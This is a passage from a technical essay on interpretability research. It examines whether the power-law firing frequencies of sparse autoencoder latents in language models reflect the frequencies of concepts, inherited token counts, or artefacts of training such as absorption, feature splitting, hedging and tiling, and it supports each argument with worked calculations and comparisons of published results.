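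Other networks stored all the features in overlapping directions. Their loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions $m$ for all three kinds of frequencies. This is because when many directions share $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about $1/m$, and these overlaps cause most of the error. The frequencies mattered only when they fell off very steeply, with $s$ above about 1.5.

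Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models. They found overlapping directions in the output layer, and a loss inversely proportional to model width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that these measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what drives scaling in the rest of the network.

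*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for training time. In the paper's model, superposition makes the loss fall as a power law with an exponent of about 1, whatever the statistics of the data.

People train SAEs because they think language models store many features in overlapping directions, but in that case we can learn least from a scaling law about how common the features are.

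Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on data without power laws. The models learned to predict random walks on a graph of 8,192 nodes joined at random by about 53,000 edges, and the walks visited most nodes about equally often. The loss still fell as a power law as parameters or data increased, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted these losses much better than exponential curves did.

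These results show that a power law in the loss is weak evidence for one in the concepts, but they don't rule out power-law frequencies for concepts in language. Barkeshli and colleagues also note that power laws might develop in a model's internal activations even when the data has none, a question they leave for later work. If this happens, an SAE could find power-law frequencies that belong to the model but match nothing in the text.

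### Forcing latents to follow Zipf's law

Ayonrinde's experiment is closer to the question because it uses SAEs directly. He designed an SAE in which every latent has a quota. In each batch, a latent with a quota of n fires only on the n tokens that match it best. Using SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, he compared uniform quotas with quotas that follow a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve with an exponent of exactly 1. Zipf quotas beat uniform ones by more than 10% on loss recovered, which measures how much of the language model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. He takes this as additional evidence that naturally occurring features are not uniformly distributed.

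That conclusion is reasonable but modest, because uniform quotas are a very weak alternative. The average latent in these SAEs fired on 0.8% of tokens, so a uniform quota would be about 12 tokens per latent in a batch of 1,536. "The" makes up about 7% of the words in the Brown Corpus, so a batch might contain it about 100 times, and a latent for "the" would have to miss most of them. At the rate Bricken and colleagues found in their data, a batch would contain about two tokens of Arabic script, so a latent for Arabic script would also have to fire on about ten unrelated tokens.

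Ayonrinde's smallest dictionary has 3,072 latents. With Zipf quotas and the offset of 6.8 that he fitted elsewhere, the most common latent would get about 800 tokens and the rarest about 2. These figures are calculated from his settings and do not appear in his paper.

Almost any set of unequal quotas would avoid the worst of these problems. Ayonrinde does not report testing log-normal quotas or power laws with other exponents, so the result isn't evidence for Zipf's law over other skewed distributions. The result would also fit the view that latents' frequencies come from word counts, since a latent for "the" needs a large quota whether it represents a concept or just a word.

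The training procedure may also have favoured Zipf quotas. Ayonrinde first trained SAEs without quotas, then fine-tuned them with quotas. In the first stage, he added a loss term that gave extra training to latents firing much less often than a fitted Zipf curve would predict. The latents' firing frequencies may therefore have been close to Zipf's law before fine-tuning, in which case uniform quotas would have disrupted them more than Zipf quotas did.

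The SAE's frequency curve is no evidence about the model's concepts, because the designer chose it. An SAE trained to a Zipf quota will follow Zipf's law even if the concepts do not. Only the loss recovered can count as evidence, and for that the SAE needs to be compared with better alternatives.

### How toy models came to assume power laws

Researchers assumed that features have power-law frequencies before anyone had measured how often latents activate in a language model. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained small networks on artificial features to see when single neurons would respond to single features. They wanted the features to be numerous, rare and very unequal in frequency, like those in language. In some experiments they made the frequency of feature $i$ proportional to $i^{-1.1}$, "motivated by Zipf's law", and cited Piantadosi's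 review of word frequencies.

This was a sensible choice for a toy model. By default, they gave all 512 features the same frequency, and their main results held for both distributions. But the exponent of 1.1 came from word frequencies. Liu and colleagues did something similar in 2025 when they cited the frequencies of words and phrases and treated tokens as the basic features of a language model.

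Many papers, including SynthSAEBench, now make this assumption, but they do not independently support it because they rely on word counts or on the same SAE curves that the assumption is meant to explain.

### What the view predicts and needs

If each latent fires exactly when its concept is present, the two frequencies are equal and the curve for latents is the curve for concepts. This leads to testable predictions, which are spelled out here because the papers above do not state them as tests:

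- For a concept that someone can count independently, the latent's firing frequency should match the count, even if no particular word or token marks the concept.
- A larger dictionary should add rarer latents at the bottom of the ranking and leave the frequencies at the top alone.
- Different text should change the frequencies as much as it changes how often the concepts occur, but a different SAE design or sparsity setting should not change them.

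Anthropic's finding that larger dictionaries include rarer concepts fits the second prediction, as Michaud and colleagues point out. The settings of TopK SAEs are harder to reconcile with the view. When Peter and Søgaard doubled the dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents, they also doubled $k$ from 64 to 128. If the smaller dictionary follows a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve with $s = 1$ and an offset of about 7.4, the smallest that keeps every frequency below 100%, extending the curve to twice as many latents adds only about 6 to L0, compared with the 64 they added. Larger offsets add somewhat more than 6.

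But L0 had to rise by 64, because $k$ sets it. Most of the extra firings must therefore come from common latents firing more often than their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, although the concepts in the text are no more common than before. A defender could reply that concepts are present to different degrees, and that an SAE with a higher $k$ detects weaker instances of them. Then the frequency of a concept depends on a threshold that the SAE's designer sets.

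The view also assumes roughly one latent per concept. In the simplest version of their theory of SAE scaling, Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features have orthogonal directions. They acknowledge that real SAEs violate these assumptions, for example through feature absorption, and that latents for combinations of concepts can also distort the frequencies.

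Latent frequencies can have the same power-law exponent as concept frequencies even if latents and concepts don't match one to one. Suppose every concept is split among $c$ latents, with one latent firing each time the concept occurs and all $c$ firing equally often. Each latent then fires $1/c$ times as often as its concept, and the concept at rank $r$ takes up ranks near $cr$. On logarithmic axes, both changes shift the line without changing its slope.

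If common concepts split into more latents than rare ones, the slope usually changes. Let the number of latents per concept be proportional to $f^{\gamma}$, where $f$ is the concept's frequency and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. As long as $s\gamma < 1$, repeating the calculation gives the latents a rank exponent of

$$s' = \frac{s(1-\gamma)}{1 - s\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a concept that is 100 times as common gets 10 times as many latents. A concept exponent of $s = 1.2$ then gives a latent exponent of $s' = 1.5$, and $s = 0.8$ gives $s'$ of about 0.67. But if $s = 1$, then $s' = 1$ for every $\gamma$. A measured exponent of 1 could therefore be correct for the concepts even when splitting has changed the frequency of every latent, so it does not show that each concept has its own latent.

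## The view that frequencies are inherited from word and token counts

A latent that fires on every occurrence of one token, and nowhere else, has the same frequency as that token. Token frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, so a dictionary full of such latents would have a Zipf-like curve even if the model had no abstract concepts and the SAE's training added no distortion.

For any latent, simple bookkeeping gives

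$$f_i = \sum_t p_t\, q_i(t)$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the text made up of token $t$, and $q_i(t)$ is the share of those occurrences on which latent $i$ fires. A pure token latent has $q_i(t) = 1$ for one token and 0 for all others. On this view, latents differ in frequency mainly because of $p_t$, which anyone can count without a model.

### Why an SAE would learn tokens

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) report that some short token sequences are millions of times more common than others in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. An SAE trained on such text can easily reduce its average error by reconstructing the common sequences well. In public SAEs for GPT-2 small, they found that more common tokens had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents. The model's activations also depend heavily on the last few tokens. Cutting the text to its last three tokens generally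 left the activations similar, even in later layers.

The sparsity penalty may also favour tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a behaviour that usually comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", but otherwise varies widely in wording. In its simplified model, the cue has one direction and the variation is spread over many. The L1 penalty shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, the cue has strength 1, and variation of total size 1 is spread over 2,500 directions. The cue keeps 95% of its strength, but a typical coordinate of the variation is only 0.02, so the penalty sets about 99% of these coordinates to zero and the SAE mostly records the cue.

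### How much of a dictionary is token-specific

Estimates of how many latents track tokens vary widely with the definition. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of latents in the GPT-2 small SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. At layer 8, 76% of latents fired on at least one token shown without context. They also labelled the first 21 latents of one layer-8 dictionary by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "told" or "example", and five more to a small set of tokens.

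Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter test in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* To pass, a latent needed at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations to be on one whole word or its variants, and its second-strongest activation could be at most 70% of its strongest. Only 364 latents passed across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, and 331 of these were in layer 0, where they made up 1.35% of the dictionary. Layer 1 had 17, and no later layer had more than four.

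This is probably an undercount. A latent that fires equally strongly on every occurrence of one word could fail the second condition, because its top two activations would be nearly equal. Cho and colleagues report similar percentages for Gemma models, but they used a different test, which selects only latents above the 99th percentile of a score in each layer. That test can't find more than about 1% of latents, so its results can't be used to estimate the true share.

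Other studies have also found that latents become less token-specific in later layers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the tokens that activate each latent most strongly. Entropy is low when these activations are concentrated on a few tokens. It rose with depth in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but not in the same way in models with random weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes two main groups of latents, distinguished by token entropy. The latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start range from those for single words and close synonyms to those for concepts with many wordings.

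Late layers still contain many latents that no general concept explains. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 65,536 for layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. For each latent, a judge looked at ten passages where it fired strongly. A latent passed if at least six of the passages shared a concept and no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern was enough to explain the firing. Only 17.2% passed. A latent with no clear pattern would also fail, so the other 82.8% are not all token latents.

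### From words to tokens

The token curve differs from the word curve because of how models divide text. Many use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token. If a pair occurs $n$ times, merging it lowers the count of each of its two parts by $n$ and creates a token with count $n$. Repeated merges therefore reduce the counts of very common tokens and add many rarer ones.

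In *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, Berman and Stapleton (2026) followed this process on a collection of film reviews. Single-character counts fitted Zipf's law poorly, but the fitted exponent approached 1 as the number of merges grew. They note that Zipf's law is less accurate for the most and least common items, and prefer to fit the middle ranks.

GPT-2's tokenizer stops after 50,000 merges, so it splits many rare words into fragments. Each fragment's count is summed over all the words that contain it, so token counts lack much of the long tail of rare words seen in word counts. The count of a common word is split among several tokens, because "The" and "the" are different tokens, as are versions with and without a space in front. If latent frequencies are inherited from token counts, changing the tokenizer should change the latents' frequency curve even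 when the text and its concepts stay the same, but the published fits do not test this.

A dictionary of token latents would also not reproduce the whole token frequency curve, because not every token has its own latent. Among Cho and colleagues' single-token latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, 5.7% were for the 1,000 most common tokens, 66.5% for tokens ranked 1,000 to 10,000, and 27.8% for rarer tokens. These rarer tokens make up about 80% of the vocabulary, so they are much less likely to have their own latent than more common ones.

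If token frequencies are proportional to $1/r$, these percentages imply an average rank exponent of about 0.9 for the latents in the middle group and about 5 for those in the rarest. The curve would then be nearly Zipfian in the middle and fall steeply after that, like the curves found by Ayonrinde and by Peter and Søgaard. The calculation uses only 331 latents, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

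### Adding broad latents

Token latents can't account for most of the firing in a typical SAE. Each position in a text has one token, so if each token has at most one latent, token latents contribute at most 1 to L0. With an L0 of 64, the other 63 firings per position must come from broader latents or from several latents on the same token.

Some broad latents fire far more often than any single word appears. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequent latents at layer 8 tracked position in the text and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) identified other very frequent latents related to parts of speech or to the model's uncertainty about the next token.

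To see how such latents change the curve, suppose a text has 50,000 kinds of token whose frequencies follow a power law with $s = 1$, so the most common makes up 8.8% of the text. A dictionary has one latent for each of the 20,000 most common tokens, plus 100 broad latents that each fire on a set of tokens making up 20% of the text.

| Rank | Frequency, token latents only | Frequency, with 100 broad latents |
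|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.088% | 20% |
| 101 | 0.087% | 8.8% |
| 200 | 0.044% | 0.088% |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | 0.0097% |
| 10,000 | 0.00088% | 0.00089% |

The broad latents make up 0.5% of the dictionary but account for about 96% of its firings. The frequency curve is flat across these top-ranked latents, then falls a hundredfold between ranks 101 and 200. It soon returns to the token curve, differing from it by only about 11% by rank 1,000. A fit to the middle ranks would therefore recover the token exponent, even though token latents account for very few of the firings.

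Real broad latents have a wide range of frequencies, which would smooth out the shelf and the fall. A Zipf-Mandelbrot curve can fit a flat head but not a steep fall just below it, because the curve's slope only increases toward $s$.

Measured frequencies are hard to reconcile with this simple mixture, because too many latents are common. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, assume Zipfian feature frequencies on the basis of token counts, much as Jermyn and colleagues relied on word counts. But they also report firing frequencies for an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M:

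| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents |
|---|---|
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 |
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 |

The top two rows contain 3,581 latents that fire on more than 0.12% of tokens. Token frequencies sum to 1, so at most 833 kinds of token can be that common in any text, and only 73 are in the invented text above. Most of these latents must therefore fire on more than one kind of token, unless many of them fire on the same few kinds. At a lower threshold, 13,594 latents fire more than 54 times per million tokens, while about 1,600 kinds of token are that common in the invented text.

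This means that latents can't simply inherit the counts of individual tokens and would have to inherit the combined counts of groups of tokens. It is still compatible with Dooms and Wilhelm's estimates, because a latent can respond most strongly to one token and still fire weakly on many others, and every firing counts toward its frequency. They also found that less common tokens tend to share a latent with others of similar meaning.

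### Concepts with many wordings

Critics of the token view can point to latents that seem to follow meaning. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same thing in several languages and in images. No single word's count can explain how often such a latent fires. Clavié and colleagues found word-like latents in their text-search models, along with both narrow and broad semantic ones.

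But some latents that seem abstract do depend on particular words. Ma and colleagues selected latents that fired much more on reasoning than on other text, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these latents, depending on the combination. Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait" from passages and tested whether latents could still detect backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan for another. The best latents from two ordinary token-level SAEs found it in under 5% of passages. A latent from an SAE trained on activations averaged over longer stretches of text found it in 66%, so the model's activations did contain the information.

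A defender of this view can also accept that many latents are abstract. If a latent fires whenever any of a concept's wordings appears, its frequency is the sum of their frequencies. The distribution of these sums can still be Zipf-like because the most common wording often contributes most of the total.

To see this, divide the 50,000 tokens of the invented text into 5,000 concepts with ten wordings each. Concept $j$ gets the tokens at ranks $j$, $j + 5{,}000$, $j + 10{,}000$ and so on, so its frequency is

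$$F_j \propto \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{1}{j + 5{,}000k}$$

For the first concept, the most common wording contributes more than 99.9% of the total. The average rank exponent is 0.99 between ranks 1 and 100, 0.84 between 100 and 1,000, and 0.59 between 1,000 and 5,000. The curve is still close to Zipf's law in the top ranks but gets shallower further down. This could help explain why Clavié and colleagues found a shallower curve for latents than for words.

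Larger groups weaken the argument. With 50 concepts of 1,000 wordings each, divided in the same way, the most common concept is only about 8 times as frequent as the least common, whereas Zipf's law would make it 50 times as frequent. The groups in real SAEs may well be large, since the average latent in a TopK dictionary of 32,768 with $k = 128$ fires as often as about 195 average tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 combined. These examples are only a rough guide to pooling in practice, because latents can overlap and can fire on only some occurrences of a token.

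Pooling also makes the token view harder to distinguish from the view that latents track concepts. On both views, the latent then represents a concept, and its frequency is the concept's frequency in the text. The views differ on whether that frequency is anything more than a sum of word counts. Even that difference is less clear if word counts depend on how often people need the concepts the words express.

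### What should happen without token counts

If token counts produce the curve, it should flatten when researchers remove or equalise them. One way is to measure each latent on a sample with equally many occurrences of every token. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its frequency becomes

$$\tilde{f}_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t q_i(t)$$

Pure token latents would then all have the same frequency, $1/V$, and latents that each cover ten wordings would all have frequency $10/V$. Any remaining differences in frequency would come from how many tokens a latent responds to and how often it responds to them in context.

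If the curve stayed just as steep, that would be strong evidence against the token view. A flatter curve would be weaker evidence for it, because common concepts tend to have common words, so equalising word frequencies also partly equalises concept frequencies.

Another way is to give the SAE less reason to learn token latents. Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table that supplies a learned vector for each token, so the latents only have to reconstruct what the table leaves out:

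$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b + W_{lookup}(t)$$

The share of latents that responded to any single token fell below 5%, and the SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. Comparing firing frequencies with and without the table would test the prediction directly, but Dooms and Wilhelm do not report these frequencies.

The closest evidence comes from an SAE that Wang and colleagues trained to predict the average activations of a neighbouring passage, a task for which a shared topic is more useful than exact wording. They measured how evenly total activation was spread over a sample of latents, with 100% meaning perfectly even. This SAE scored 32.5%, more than five times the score of an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents. A pure Zipf curve over 8,192 latents, the size of their initial sample, would score about 8%.

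The token view predicts a result in this direction. But the measure combines how often latents fire with how strongly they fire, and the new SAE also encoded whole passages instead of single tokens. Averaging over a passage could spread activation more evenly even if token counts had no effect on the original curve.

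## The view that dictionary training produces the distribution

Word counts and concept frequencies are properties of the text, so neither can explain why two SAEs for the same model have different frequency curves. Published exponents for Gemma 2 models range from 0.57 to 1.20. Some of that variation probably comes from fitting different ranges of ranks, but the SAEs also differed in design and training.

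A third explanation of the curve is that training itself makes latents fire unequally. In the strong version, training would produce a power law regardless of how the concepts were distributed. In the weaker version, training alters a curve whose basic shape comes from the concepts or the tokens. There is good evidence for the weaker version but very little for the strong one.

### A fixed budget of firings

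Some of the bending follows from arithmetic. As calculated earlier, a dictionary of 32,768 latents that follows a pure Zipf law cannot have an L0 above about 11. At an L0 of 32, its most common latent would have to fire 2.9 times per token, but a latent can fire at most once per token. With Ayonrinde's offset of 6.8, the same L0 gives a top frequency of about 0.49, which is possible. The table extends this calculation to other values of L0, for the same width and $s = 1$.

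| L0 | Top frequency under a pure Zipf law | Latents that would exceed 100% | Smallest offset that avoids this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 5.8 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 11.7 | 11 | 16 |
| 256 | 23.3 | 23 | 37 |

An offset of 6.8 is therefore almost entirely forced if L0 is 64, but nearly three times what is needed if L0 is 32.

A shallower slope also raises the limit on L0. Without any offset, the limit at this width rises from 11 to about 54 if $s = 0.74$ and about 200 if $s = 0.57$. If a designer keeps raising L0 at a fixed width, the curve must eventually flatten, either at the head or along its whole length.

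The budget does not explain why frequencies are unequal, because L0 would also be 32 if each of the 32,768 latents fired on about 0.1% of tokens.

### Uneven updates

In most SAEs, a latent learns from a token only if it fires on it. Ayonrinde suggests that rarely used latents therefore receive fewer updates, become less useful, and fire even less, until they stop firing entirely. This complements his comparison with preferential attachment, in which latents that start out ahead keep gaining.

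Gao and colleagues had already tried to revive dead latents with an extra loss term. It takes the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and trains a set of dead latents to produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Ayonrinde's extra training for underused latents applies the same loss to latents that still fire. He wanted to prevent latents from dying, including those that had already been revived. Both versions reduced the number of dead latents, which is good evidence that uneven updates affect the low-frequency end of the curve.

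It is less clear that they could produce the rest of the distribution. Preferential attachment models that lead to power laws usually keep adding new items, whereas a dictionary has all its latents from the start. With a fixed set of $N = 32{,}768$ latents, if each starts with one firing and each further firing goes to a latent with probability proportional to its firings so far, the latent at rank $r$ eventually has about $\ln(N/r)/N$ of all firings. The latent at rank 100 then fires only about 5 times as often as the one at rank 10,000, compared with 100 times under Zipf's law.

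Stronger reinforcement or a more unequal start would give a steeper curve. Restarting dead latents, as Bricken and colleagues did, is a little like adding new ones. So preferential attachment could still be part of the explanation, but it does not necessarily produce Zipf's law.

Ayonrinde's plot of an untrained SAE also fits this idea poorly. The steep drop in frequency begins much further down the ranking after training than before, so training seems to have spread firings over many more latents. If training mainly helped latents that were already ahead, we would expect firings to become concentrated in fewer latents. The extra loss for dead latents may have caused some of this spread.

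### When specific latents take over from general ones

Absorption changes how often latents fire, and a very small experiment can reproduce the effect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) generated artificial activations from four features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did, as "elephant" implies "animal". The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, so its firing frequency fell from 25% to 20%, although the feature was as common as before.

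The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the parent and child features have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$, each of length 1. If each feature has its own latent, an input containing both activates two latents at strength 1, and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. The SAE can instead give the child's latent the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and switch off the parent's latent on that input. One latent at strength $\sqrt{2}$ then reconstructs the input just as well, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but the same change frees one of its $k$ places for another latent.

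Real SAEs do the same. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent that fires on tokens beginning with "s" does not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" does. The "short" latent is about a fifth as closely aligned with the direction for "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

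An invented example shows how large the effect on frequencies could be. A parent concept is present on 10% of tokens, always with exactly one of 100 child concepts, such as particular animals. The children's frequencies follow Zipf's law, from 1.9% of tokens for the most common to 0.019% for the rarest. A larger dictionary has latents for more of the children, and each of these latents absorbs the parent completely.

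| Children with their own latents | Frequency of the parent's latent | Its rank in the family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 1 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2 |
| 100 | 0% | Dead |

The parent is equally common in every row. With 50 children, its latent fires less often than the latent for the most common child, so even the ranking of the two by frequency is wrong.

Absorption flattens the whole curve if common concepts lose a larger share of their firings than rare ones, which seems likely because general concepts have more specific concepts under them. But the losses would have to be very uneven to explain the lowest exponents. Absorption would turn a concept exponent of 1 into the 0.74 that Michaud and colleagues measured only if concepts at rank 100 kept about 30% as large a share of their firings as concepts at rank 10,000.

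### One concept, several latents

Feature splitting also affects frequencies, but often leaves each latent easy to interpret. Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate latents for tokens starting with uppercase "L" and lowercase "l". Neither latent's frequency matches that of tokens starting with the letter in either case, but the sum of the two may be close.

Other splits are harder to spot. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes "feature sharding", in which several latents have nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations changed its output in almost the same way. A frequency curve counts these as two latents, although their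 effects suggest that the model may treat them as one thing.

Zhang and Wang found that in about 22% of pairs of latents with similar directions, the two latents fired at largely separate positions, as in sharding. In another 15%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired.

### Merging concepts in small dictionaries

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but causes hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents for all the features, each latent tends to mix in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to be sparse. Representing two features badly can give a smaller reconstruction error than representing one well and ignoring the other.

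The first experiment used an SAE with a single latent and data with two features. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the latent's direction became a mixture of both. Its firing frequency did not change, since every input with the second feature also contained the first. This mixing, called hedging, can therefore change what a latent represents without changing the frequency curve.

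Frequencies can change when the features are merely correlated. In another version, the first feature appeared in 25% of inputs, and the second appeared in 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of those without it. The second feature therefore appeared alone in 7.5% of inputs, so a latent that fired for either feature would fire on 32.5% of inputs. The SAE hedged when the L1 penalty was weak, but learned the first feature cleanly when the penalty was strong enough to prevent the extra firings.

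To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the existing latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents took over. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected by chance. For Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Wider dictionaries also have more absorption, so changing the width reduces one distortion but increases the other.

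Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, reach a related conclusion from theory. They assume that concepts have perpendicular directions and are either fully present or absent. If every latent matches one concept, then

$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

where $D$ is the average squared error and $R$ is L0. Adding a latent for a concept present on 10% of tokens raises L0 by 0.1 and lowers the error by 0.1, so the total never changes.

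If two concepts often occur together, merging them into one latent can work better than representing only one of them. Suppose each concept is present on 10% of tokens and both are present on 8%. An SAE with a latent for only one concept has an L0 of 0.10 and an error of 0.10. A single latent that represents both and fires only when both are present has an L0 of 0.08 and an error of 0.04. The merged latent is better on both measures, but the frequency curve then contains one entry at 8% instead of two at 10%. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that the best SAE for a limited budget often mixes concepts, and that how much it mixes them depends on which concepts occur together in the data.

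### Many latents for one continuous property

Splitting could become extreme for concepts that vary continuously, such as positions on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. They adapted a model of how neural networks allocate capacity to find out how many latents each concept would get.

In the model, concept $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, and the remaining loss when it is present is $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly, so extra latents remain useful for a long time. An SAE with $N$ latents minimises

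$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one concept to another brings no gain. One more latent must therefore be worth the same for every concept, which means that $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is constant. Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

This is the kind of uneven splitting considered earlier, in which common concepts get more latents than rare ones. When $\beta$ is near zero, a concept's number of latents is almost proportional to its frequency.

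If concept frequencies follow a power law with $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the number of latents per concept does too:

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The scaling depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common concepts take up a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary is. The number of concepts with at least one latent then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$.

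A single continuous concept may take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common concept could be tiled, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$. In their simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts.

The paper does not work out how tiling would change the frequency curve, but the model makes the calculation easy if each concept's latents divide its occurrences equally without overlap, so that each latent has a frequency of $p_i/n_i$. With 32,768 latents, $\alpha = 0.1$ (a rank exponent of 1.1 for the concepts) and $\beta = 0.5$, the most common concept takes roughly the first 820 ranks. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, firing frequency falls by a factor of only about 7, an average exponent of 0.42, and then the curve steepens to about 1.2. The exponent of about 1.4 given by the earlier formula for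 splitting applies only far down the ranking. A fit to the middle ranks could therefore make concept frequencies look far more equal than they are.

When $\beta < \alpha$, the curve can become almost flat. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the same dictionary would contain latents for only about 700 concepts, and the most frequent latent would fire 1.6 times as often as the least frequent. Measured curves are much steeper, falling by factors of 14 to 250 between ranks 100 and 10,000. If the model is roughly right, tiling on that scale isn't happening in those SAEs.

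Experiments with artificial shapes also suggest that tiling is limited. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surface of a sphere, the SAEs could in some cases use at least 10,000 latents before the loss stopped improving. For spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. But all these points were at the same distance from the centre, as if the concept were always present with the same strength. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, in both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs.

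Michaud and colleagues think varying strength is more realistic and say this result is probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling. If a concept in $d$ dimensions gets only $2d$ latents, they divide its frequency by a modest factor, so the slope barely changes unless common concepts tend to have more dimensions than rare ones.

They also looked in Gemma Scope SAEs for tiling, which should produce latents with nearly identical directions. Most latents had no neighbour that close. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, a small group did, but each one's nearest neighbour was dead over more than 250 million tokens and so could not be tiling anything.

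### Sparsity settings and SAE designs

L0 can be wrong even when a dictionary has exactly the right number of latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests this with artificial data in which 11 features are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed features in every latent, most severely in those for common features. With an L0 of 18, it also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

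The latents' frequencies must be wrong in both cases, because the true features' frequencies sum to 11. With an L0 of 5, the latents together fire only 45% as often as the features occur, and with an L0 of 18 they fire 64% more often. Researchers do not know the true number of concepts per token in a language model, so they cannot tell whether the latents' frequencies even have the right total.

Zhang and Wang compared 610 SAEs of seven designs, trained on several language models, and recorded how often each SAE's most frequent latent fired. The table gives medians for six of the designs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary between tokens. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested smaller dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

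| Design | Frequency of the most common latent | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 59.7% | 100 |
| BatchTopK | 74.9% | 49 |
| Standard ReLU with L1 | 99.0% | 354 |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 50 |
| JumpReLU | 99.8% | 682 |
| Gated | 99.9% | 1,383 |

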